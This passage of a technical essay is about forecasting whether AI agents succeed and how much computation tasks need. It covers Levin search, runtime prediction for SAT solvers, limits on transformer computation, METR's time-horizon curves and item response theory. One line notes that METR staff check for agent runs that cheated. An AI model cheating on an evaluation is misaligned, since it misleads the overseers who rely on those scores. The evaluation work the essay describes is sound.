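If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For a weaker reasoner, it can be much smaller. For example, a long RSA-encrypted message might order either an attack or a retreat, with equal chances. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted text contains 1 bit of information about the order, because it determines the message. A reader who can't break the encryption can't do better than a 50/50 guess, so the usable information is about 0. Decrypting the message raises it to 1 bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, which is impossible for ordinary mutual information.

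*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of this measure for single cases and notes that it can be negative. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% without the input and 40% with it, the input supplied 2 bits. If the input instead lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, it supplied −1 bit.

These definitions describe factoring correctly. If V contains the programs that finish within an hour on a laptop, a 20-digit number supplies all the usable information about its factors and a 617-digit number supplies almost none. But measuring usable information takes examples with known answers, which a forecaster with one unsolved task doesn't have. Xu and colleagues estimate it by fitting the best predictor with and without the input and comparing the losses. Their bound on the estimate's error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the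 bound takes four times as many examples.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what a time-limited observer can learn from what merely looks random. Among all programs that can generate the data and compute its probabilities within T steps, they pick the one that minimises

length of the program + average number of bits needed to describe the data with it

The first term is the *epiplexity*, which measures learnable structure, and the second is the *time-bounded entropy*. Suppose a secure generator stretches a secret 256-bit seed into a million random-looking bits. The Shannon entropy is only 256 bits, because the seed determines the output. For an observer who can't recover the seed, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, and the epiplexity is close to zero because there is no pattern to learn.

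The time-bounded entropy could in principle give a forecast. For the 617-digit number, the uncertainty about the factors stays near 1,000 bits while the time limit T is small and falls to zero once T is long enough to factor the number. The T at which it falls is the computing time the forecaster wants to predict. But finding that T requires knowing the best program for every time limit, and a forecaster who knew that would already have the answer.

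Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity in practice by training neural networks on a dataset and measuring the area between the loss curve and the final loss. They use these estimates to judge which data is worth training on, not how much computation a task requires. They warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good results on any specific task.

### Levin search and conceptual jump size

Levin search, an older idea that Leonid Levin published in 1973, gives an actual running time in seconds. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives the shorter ones more time. A program of l bits has a prior probability of 2^−l, the chance of producing it by flipping coins. The search sets a time limit t, runs each program for at most t × 2^−l steps, and checks every output. If no output passes, it doubles t and repeats. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) shows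 that this search is as fast as the fastest program for the task, apart from a factor of 2^l, where l is that program's length.

Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of algorithmic probability, called the resulting cost the *conceptual jump size*:

CJS = t(s) / P(s)

Here t(s) is the running time of a solution program s, including the time to check its output, and P(s) is its prior probability. A program that runs for 1 millisecond and has a prior probability of 2^−20 gets about a millionth of the search time, so the search takes about 1,050 seconds to finish running it.

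*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) puts the total search time at no more than twice the CJS, or about 2,100 seconds here. The factor of two arises because the search doubles its time limit each round, so the final limit can be almost twice the one needed. This bound assumes that each round resumes the programs where the last one paused them. Restarting them can double the search time again, a factor that *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* counts separately.

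A prior that gives the program a higher probability reduces the CJS in proportion. If the same program had a prior probability of 2^−10, the CJS would be about one second. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), Levin writes that the big catch is that every wasted bit in the program doubles the time. He also points out that optimal search gives a measure of complexity for individual tasks, which are what a forecaster normally has, while the usual theory covers only families of tasks.

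The formula gives sensible answers for the earlier examples. If each of the lock's million codes counts as a program with a probability of one in a million, the CJS is a million tests. That is always enough to find the code, and is twice the average number needed. For the 617-digit number, a program that tries every possible divisor is only a few lines long, so its prior probability raises the CJS relatively little. Its running time makes the CJS astronomical.

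Useful programs are long, which makes their CJS very large. A 100-bit program is only about a dozen characters of text, but if it runs for a millisecond, its CJS is about 4 × 10^19 years. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* states that the factor of 2^l limits the method and that the search is effective only when answers can be checked quickly.

Reusing previous solutions can make a search much shorter. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) notes that the CJS grows exponentially with the information a new concept adds to what the system already has. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a search that stores its solutions so that later programs can reuse them. If 15 of the 20 bits in the example spell out a routine that is already stored, and a new program can call it with 5 bits, the program shrinks to 10 bits and the search time drops from 17 minutes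 to a second.

### A language model as the prior

A language model can serve as the prior. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) notes that such models encode probability distributions over programs, and it examines Levin's guarantees with a language model in place of the universal computer. Given the bug report about empty passwords, the model assigns each possible fix a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

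This product is very sensitive to the quality of the model. If a fix has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 98%, the whole fix has a probability of about 1 in 57. At 90% per token, it is about 1 in 1.4 billion. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because many different fixes may be correct, and P should be the total probability of all the fixes the grader would accept.

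That total is the agent's success rate on a single attempt. If one attempt in eight succeeds and each attempt takes two minutes, t/P is 16 minutes. This is also the average time to the first success when the attempts are independent and somebody checks each one. The forecaster can calculate the probability of a particular fix without running the agent, but only if they already have a correct fix. For an unsolved task, the forecaster has to estimate P from attempts at it or from experience with similar tasks.

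### Predicting the runtime of classical solvers

Computer scientists have decades of this kind of experience with conventional search programs. A SAT solver, for example, looks for true/false values that make a logical formula true. It can solve one formula in milliseconds and take hours on another of the same size, and theory explains little of the difference. In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012) therefore use data to train models that predict runtime, called *empirical hardness models* or *empirical performance models*.

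The model's input is a list of features of each problem. Hutter and colleagues use 138 for SAT, 121 for mixed integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers) and 64 for the travelling salesperson problem. Some are simple, such as the ratio of variables to constraints. Others describe the graph that links variables to constraints. The *probing features* come from running a solver for a few seconds and recording its progress, so the forecast relies partly on a brief attempt at the problem.

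The researchers ran 11 solvers on 35 collections of problems and stopped any run that reached one hour. They then fitted several kinds of model to the logarithm of the runtime and tested them on problems left out of the fitting. A random forest, which averaged the predictions of ten decision trees, did best overall. Each tree sorts problems into groups by their features and predicts the average for the group.

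On a mixture of SAT competition problems, the runtimes of the solver Minisat ranged over almost six orders of magnitude, and the forest's typical error was slightly less than a factor of 3. Accuracy varied widely between collections:

| Solver and problems | Average runtime | Time to compute all features | Typical error, simplest features | Typical error, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minisat, software verification | 0.89 s | 59 s | factor of 1.8 | factor of 1.2 |
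| Minisat, hardware verification | 834 s | 136 s | factor of 13 | factor of 1.5 |
| Minisat, industrial problems | 1,146 s | 231 s | factor of 9 | factor of 3.3 |
| Gurobi, mixed optimisation problems | 992 s | 23 s | factor of 20 | factor of 15 |

The average runtimes are too low wherever runs hit the one-hour limit, because Hutter and colleagues counted those runs as taking exactly an hour. They later got better predictions by treating such runs as censored.

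In the first row, computing the features took 66 times as long as solving the problem. The simplest features took almost no time to compute, but for hardware verification their typical error was a factor of 13. In the last row, the error was a factor of 15 even with the full set of features, probably because the collection was so varied. Simpler models did far worse on such varied collections. For one solver, a form of linear regression made a few predictions so extreme that its typical error was 270 million orders of magnitude.

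Rough predictions are good enough for some decisions. SATzilla, a program that picks a solver for each formula, used regression models that were often accurate only to within a factor of ten, but it won five medals in each of the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions.

All these models need training runs of the same solver on similar problems, because a feature such as the ratio of constraints to variables can affect runtime differently in different solvers. The reported errors also apply only to new problems from the same collections as the training problems. For a language-model agent, a forecaster would also have to choose the features, and there is no agreed list of what to measure in a bug report.

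### Heavy tails and restarts

Many solvers make random choices, so even a perfect list of features couldn't predict their runtime exactly. *A Reinforcement Learning based Reset Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2024) recounts Gomes and Selman's explanation that, on the same formula, one random seed may lead to a quick solution and another to a very long search. The runtimes often have a *heavy tail*, which *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) defines as meaning that the probability of still running falls more slowly than any exponential. A run that has already lasted a long time is then likely to last much longer.

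Restarting can remove the long tail of run times. Suppose half of all runs take 1 minute and the other half take 100 minutes. A single run takes 50.5 minutes on average. Someone who restarts any run that hasn't finished after 1 minute needs two attempts on average, or 2 minutes.

Restarts can reduce computation by a larger factor on larger problems. *Restart method and exponential acceleration of random 3-SAT instances resolutions* found that, for one class of random formulas with N variables, computation grew as 2^(0.035N) for a single run and as N × 2^(0.011N) with restarts. For large formulas, adding 100 variables therefore multiplies the computation by about 11 for a single run, but by only a little over 2 with restarts.

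Restarts don't always help, because they throw away progress. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) found that restarts hurt every search method it tested on the Market Split Problem.

A forecast of time-to-success has to specify when the solver will give up and start again. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* fits success curves to one solver's runtimes and finds that a Weibull distribution, a common model for waiting times, describes more of them than the previously used lognormal distribution. Another option is to update the forecast during the run. *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems* (2013) builds models that predict a run's length and proposes using them to adjust the stopping point while the solver works. Bai and colleagues found that agents also vary from run to run.

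### Limits on what a transformer can compute

Some researchers have tried to work out, without data, which tasks a model can't do. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, turns each token into a list of d numbers and compares every token with the others. For N tokens, these comparisons take on the order of N² × d operations. Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that a model can't correctly carry out a task that requires more computation than this.

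"Hallucination Stations: On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models" starts from the observation that a model does the same amount of work on every prompt of a given length. On the paper's test system, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, always performs 109,243,372,873 operations on 17 tokens, whether the prompt asks for an essay or an equation. The paper then applies the time-hierarchy theorem, a 1965 result that some problems can be solved in a larger amount of time but not in a smaller one. It concludes that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, with n smaller than N, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate".

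The conclusion doesn't follow, because the time-hierarchy theorem proves only that some problems are too hard for a given time limit, not that any particular task is one of them. Matrix multiplication, one of the paper's examples, fits within the limit. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices in the usual way takes a million multiplications. The prompt must contain all 20,000 entries, so N² is at least 400 million, well above the work required.

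The formula also greatly underestimates the actual computation for short prompts. For 17 tokens and this model's d of 3,072, N² × d is about 0.9 million, but the measured figure is more than 100,000 times higher. Most of the computation on short prompts is multiplication by the model's weights, which takes about two operations per weight for each token.

The limit's main weakness for forecasting is that it applies to producing *one* token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning repeats the computation 10,000 times, and each step can use the results of earlier ones. An ordinary processor also does only a little work per step. *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that transformers are computationally universal, meaning that under idealised assumptions they can carry out any computation given enough steps. Finzi and colleagues also mention that a model can go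 beyond a fixed number of sequential operations by writing out its reasoning.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, for two reasons. The first is that every step still has the same bounded complexity, which is true but doesn't bound the total computation. The second is that the token budget is often far too small, which can be a serious limit. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, so even at two tokens per move, writing them all out would exceed the 2-million-token budget for the login bug.

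That limit disappears if the agent can use tools and the grader accepts a file. A program of a few lines can write out all the moves in about a second. Tools also help with another of their examples, checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. They calculate that this requires comparing about 10^17 routes, assuming the agent uses no shortcuts, but a standard method that reuses the best partial routes needs only about 420 million steps, which a tool can do in seconds. Sikka and Sikka accept that several language models working together can do more than one, and an agent that calls a model hundreds of times and runs programs in between also goes beyond a single model call.

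Tools don't remove the limits of computation. An agent with a laptop still can't factor the 617-digit number by any publicly known method. A forecaster can rule out a task if every known method would exceed the combined computing budget of the model and its tools, but few tasks people give agents come close to that limit.

### Worst-case complexity and tokens

Tasks within these limits might still use more tokens if they have a longer worst-case running time. Wu and colleagues tested this with five open-weight models on twelve textbook problems. They generated lists of 10 to 100 items, with 32 examples of each problem at each size, and told the models to reason step by step without tools. They then ranked the problems once by average tokens used and once by worst-case running time. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.008 and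 0.213 for all five models.

Here are six of the problems, with tokens averaged over models and sizes:

| Problem | Worst-case time for the best standard method | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Find four numbers with a given sum | n³ | 1,968 |
| Find any subset with a given sum | 2ⁿ | 3,508 |
| Sort a list | n log n | 5,466 |
| Find the longest increasing subsequence | n log n | 7,907 |
| Find four numbers with a sum closest to a target | n³ | 10,926 |
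| Fill a knapsack with the most valuable items | n × capacity | 12,421 |

Sorting took more tokens than subset sum, even though subset sum is NP-hard. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a sorted list is long and gives the model many chances to make errors, while a model can often find a subset by looking at a few numbers. Finding four numbers with the sum closest to a target took over five times as many tokens as finding four that match it exactly, although the two problems have the same worst-case time. A model can stop at the first exact match, but to find the closest sum it has to rule out better answers.

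The result is consistent with complexity theory, which describes the hardest cases and how computation grows with problem size. The subset-sum examples were probably easy, since all the numbers in the sample prompt are below 100. A list of 100 such numbers has about 10^30 subsets but fewer than 10,000 possible sums, so a typical target would have an enormous number of solutions. Twelve problems are also a small sample. If the true correlation were 0.5, a sample of this size would have a correlation of 0.2 or less about one time in six. But a forecaster would clearly have learned very little about how much computation these tasks took by looking up their worst-case complexity.

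Wu and colleagues propose a replacement, which they call LLM Complexity. A model writes up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning on each example. The researchers cut the text off at a series of budgets from 1,000 tokens upwards and make the model answer from what it has so far. They plot the share of correct answers against the logarithm of the budget, and define

LLM Complexity = 1 − (average height of this curve)

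Suppose accuracy is 0%, 20%, 60%, 80% and 80% at budgets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The accuracy curve's average height is 0.5, so the complexity is also 0.5. A task with 50% accuracy at every budget gets the same score, although its chance of success at 2,000 tokens is 50% instead of 20%. The curve is therefore more useful than the score for forecasting.

Drawing the curve requires graded runs, and with twelve problems, ten sizes per problem and 32 examples per size, the reasoning alone takes about 61 million tokens per model. Some of that work may carry over to other models, because they tend to agree on which tasks are hard. The average rank correlation between models was 0.834 on the twelve problems, although counting the tokens each model wrote gave 0.836. On 200 mathematics problems, agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.35 to 0.68. The scores barely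 correlated with difficulty labels that another language model assigned to approximate human judgment.

The rankings may not hold for agents with tools. An agent that can run Python can sort 100 numbers with a single command and solve the knapsack problem, which required the most compute of the twelve, with a short program.

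## Predicting success from how long a task takes people

A forecaster who can't work out how much computation a task requires may still be able to judge how long it would take a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human completion times in its best-known measure of agents, the *time horizon*. An agent's time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks that the agent has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. A forecast then combines the agent's horizon with an estimate of how long the new task would take a person.

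Human time here measures a task's difficulty, not the agent's running time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours. The owner of the login bug can't use the horizon to tell whether a run will stay within one hour and 2 million tokens.

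### How METR measures a time horizon

METR needs human completion times and agent results for the same tasks. The suite it used until the autumn of 2026 has 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks them down into 157 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, five research-engineering projects, and 66 small software actions that take less than a minute.

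For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals with about five years of experience to do the work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid timing, so METR uses an expert's estimate for them.

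The agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Staff check for runs that cheated and for token limits that were too tight, so the success rates assume a fairly generous budget. For each agent, METR then fits a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50%. The number β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and α sets the overall level. The log-odds reach 0 at t = 2^(α/β), so this is the 50% horizon, h. The same curve in terms of h is

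p = 1 / (1 + e^(β log₂(t/h)))

### A forecast for a new task

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, is a convenient example because two points on its curve are public. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's results for it: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those times are 2.45 doublings apart, and going from 50% to 80% adds 1.39 to the log-odds, so β is 1.39/2.45, or 0.565. Each doubling of the human time multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.565, or 0.57. That gives the following forecasts:

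| Human time | Forecast for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The human time is the harder input to get. Timing a person on the login bug would mean fixing the bug, so the forecaster has to estimate. The estimate should be for someone new to the project, because METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project. If a newcomer would need an hour and the owner, who knows the code, would need 10 minutes, using the owner's time raises the forecast from 66% to 89%.

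A forecaster who is unsure how long a task takes people should average the success forecasts for the possible times. If 15 minutes, one hour and four hours are equally likely, the average forecast is a 64% chance of success.

The horizon is uncertain too. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the curve is as steep as GPT-5's, the forecast chance of success on a five-hour task is 30% at the bottom of that range and 76% at the top. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

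These intervals are wide because METR had few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to only 31. Of the 96 longer tasks with measured human times, about ten took more than 5.5 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The estimates also depend more on the method of analysis when an agent passes nearly every task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one fitting mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

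### What a 50% forecast means for one task

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, so the agent's chance of solving any one of them may differ from 50%. METR found that the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This limits how accurate a forecast based on human time can be. Forecasting a 50% chance of success for every one of these tasks is well calibrated, but gives a Brier score of 0.25. If a forecaster could tell the three groups apart, and each attempt at a mixed task had a 50% chance of success, the score would fall to about 0.08. A second attempt would help only with the mixed tasks.

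Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. They checked how often all of an agent's repeated runs on a task had the same result. If an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes people, and the runs were independent, this would happen for about 60% of agent-task pairs, but it happened for 83%.

The variation also affects horizons for higher success rates. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving a typical one-hour task, but half of one-hour tasks are 3 log-odds easier than that and half are 3 log-odds harder. The agent solves 99% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. The hard tasks lower the average much more than the easy ones raise it, because success can't go above 100%.

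*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) calculates separate horizons for a task of typical difficulty and for a random task. For a model that was probably Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was around 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. One of METR's researchers replied that its method is closer to the random version and couldn't explain why Moss's random-task figure was so low. Someone who knows only a task's length needs the random version, and the dispute leaves that horizon uncertain by a factor of about eight.

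### A constant failure rate

The logistic curve fits the data but doesn't explain why longer tasks are harder. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed an explanation in which a task consists of many steps and the agent must get all of them right. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of the time the task takes a person, and this chance is the only number needed to describe each agent.

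To derive the curve, divide a task of length t into n equal steps. If λ is the failure rate per hour of human time, each short step fails with probability λt/n. The chance of passing them all is

(1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the steps get smaller

This equals one half when t is the 50% horizon h, so λ = ln 2 / h, and

p = (1/2)^(t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 hours, or about 19 minutes.

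Ord drew these curves over METR's graphs for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that they fit about as well as the logistic ones overall, better for some agents and worse for others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15. The formula is less accurate for GPT-5, predicting 44 minutes when METR estimated 25. Neither comparison is a reliable test, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. METR warns in its list of limitations that, for this reason, better results on *hard* tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

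Ord also noticed that people's success rates don't follow the formula. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord puts the constant-rate prediction for 12 hours at 6.25%, but this mistakenly halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it. The correct figure is 0.4%, so people exceed the prediction by far more than Ord thought.

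### A falling failure rate

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as the task goes on:

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

The shape, k, determines how the failure rate changes over the course of a task. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the rate falls, so with k = 0.6, for example, the failure rate at four hours is 57% of the rate at one hour.

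Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. The estimate for people was 0.37. Stronger models had lower failure rates overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

Here are the forecasts for an agent with a one-hour horizon under each curve. The logistic column uses the slope calculated for GPT-5.

| Human time | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic |
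|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 86% | 88% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 76% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 16% |
| *80% horizon* | *19 minutes* | *9 minutes* | *11 minutes* |
| *99% horizon* | *52 seconds* | *3 seconds* | *13 seconds* |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the failure rate probably isn't constant. He found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, which is more convincing than a better fit alone because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord describes the values as clustering around 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range for the best models. The choice of k matters for long tasks. With k = 0.9, the four-hour forecast is 9% instead of 20%.

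The data don't show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is better. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven models, with the logistic slightly ahead overall. The curves give similar forecasts near the horizon and very different ones far from it. In Ord's comparison, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's, a bigger gap than in the table. A time horizon is close to useless for forecasting whether an agent can do a job that has to work 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, and estimates in its list of limitations that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled.

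Hamilton interprets the falling failure rate as a sign that agents get better as a task goes on, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, as Ord pointed out in a footnote to the original essay. METR's data contain only one result per run, not the time at which the agent went wrong. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks of every length are easy. Its success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks, 41% on two-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others, which suggests that much of the effect comes from such a mixture.

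The two explanations lead to different advice about splitting up work. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* argues that dividing a long plan among several agents is a mistake, because each new agent starts again at the high initial failure rate. With k = 0.6 and a one-hour horizon, there is a 6% chance that four agents working an hour each would all succeed, compared with 20% for one agent doing the whole job. In the mixture example, splitting makes no difference. For example, an easy four-hour task has a 66% chance of success whether one agent does it or four do.

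### Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes

The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve that never decreases and is the same for every model. In a second version, they also let each task's difficulty differ from the average for its length.

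To check the forecasts, they grouped the tasks into 79 families, hid a fifth of the families at a time, and predicted the results on the hidden ones. This is close to predicting how a known agent will do on an unfamiliar kind of software task. Both versions did better than a logistic baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy, but for most individual models the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

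The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Between 2 and 30 minutes, human time hardly predicts which tasks an agent will solve. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This matters less for current agents, because the logistic curve fitted badly mainly for GPT-4-era models, whose horizons were in or near the flat stretch. For the strongest models, all the curves nearly coincide. However, METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and there could be another flat or steep stretch above that length.

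### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it often comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post from November, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in these times when estimating time horizons, which widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times from successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

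The growth rate of horizons was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. That stability helps when extrapolating the trend, but a forecast for one task depends on the horizon itself. With GPT-5's slope, changing the horizon by a factor of 2.3 moves a 50% forecast to 34% or 66%, depending on the direction.

Some of this error cancels out because the forecast depends only on the ratio t/h. If METR's times are all 30% too short and the forecaster's estimate for the new task is also 30% too short, the forecast is still right. The forecaster should therefore estimate the time METR would have recorded, ignoring failures as METR does, even if another method would estimate how long the work takes more accurately.

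### Other kinds of work

A horizon measured on software tasks may not apply to other kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. If that ratio held for GPT-5, its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on software tasks would correspond to about 1.4 to 3.4 minutes on these visual tasks.

In some domains, human time may not predict success at all. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, according to METR's list of limitations. Price should roughly reflect the hours involved, and the METR researcher who wrote the list didn't know why the correlation was missing. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

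An agent's success rate can vary widely with the kind of task. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

The two-to-four-hour range applies to the 46% figure. If the other two figures cover tasks of any length, length could explain part of the gap between them. With GPT-5's slope, the serving tasks would have to be about 20 times as long as the monitoring tasks for length to explain all of it. If both figures are for two-to-four-hour tasks, length can explain very little of the gap, since doubling it would lower the success rate only from 79% to 68%. Either way, a forecaster choosing between these jobs would probably learn more from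 the kind of work than from how long it takes. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the rates may not apply to the work they keep.

In November 2026, METR extended its measurements with a new suite that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The post's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is now about a human working week. That is longer than any task in the old suite, and the human times for the added tasks are estimates.

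The update also tested judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't rate any of the designs as useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A week-long horizon on tasks that a program can grade is therefore poor evidence that an agent can do an afternoon's work that depends on judgment. Even on software tasks, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it assessed their work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

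### Inferring human time from agents' results

Timing people is expensive, and most benchmarks have no human times. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate the times from the results of AI models instead. They start with a standard formula from educational testing:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. They fit these numbers to a large table of which models solved which tasks, and then use METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into human time with a straight line:

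log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. If a 30-minute task lies on the line, a task two units harder should take a person about two and a half hours.

On METR's tasks, difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (an R² of 0.81). Those tasks range from seconds to many hours, which makes a high R² easier to reach. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges not used to fit the line, R² was 0.45, but 92.3% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the fastest human time. Liu and colleagues left out challenges that no model had solved because the method can't give them a reliable difficulty, though a forecast of failure would be most useful for those challenges.

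BRIDGE is useful for expressing a benchmark in human hours, but it adds little to a forecast of success because it requires other models' runs on the task. A forecaster who has those runs can put the task's difficulty and the new agent's ability directly into the formula for p. Converting the difficulty into hours and then using a time horizon would only add error.

Liu and colleagues also tried estimating task times without any runs, by giving Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 the task description and asking how long an expert would take. On SWE-bench Verified, the two models barely distinguished between the longer tasks. On Cybench, they ranked the challenges roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times, so a forecast based on their estimates would be too pessimistic.

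## Predicting success from task features and agent ability

BRIDGE uses a formula from educational testing to estimate how long tasks take humans. The formula gives the probability of success from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, so a forecaster who only wants that probability can skip the conversion to human time. The forecaster can estimate difficulty from human time, from other agents' results on the same task or, if no agent has tried it, from features such as how precisely a bug report describes the error.

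### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is the branch of statistics that testing bodies use to score exams such as the SAT. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This is the BRIDGE formula with a = 1. The log-odds of success are the agent's ability θ minus the task's difficulty b, so an agent has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% on a task one unit easier and 27% on a task one unit harder. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the forecasts unchanged, so an ability figure can't be interpreted without knowing its scale.

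Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties from a table of which agents solved which tasks, choosing the values that make those results most likely. *CWE-bench* (2026) did this for current agents, each of which tried the benchmark's 250 defensive security tasks four times. The agents fell into three tiers. On the task of median difficulty, the top tier (which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) has a predicted success rate of 77%, the middle tier 61% and the bottom tier 42%. The formula uses these rates to predict success on any other task. On a task one unit harder than the median, the predicted rates are 55%, 37% and 21%. Sixty-six of the tasks have a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so it is predicted to fail them more often than not.

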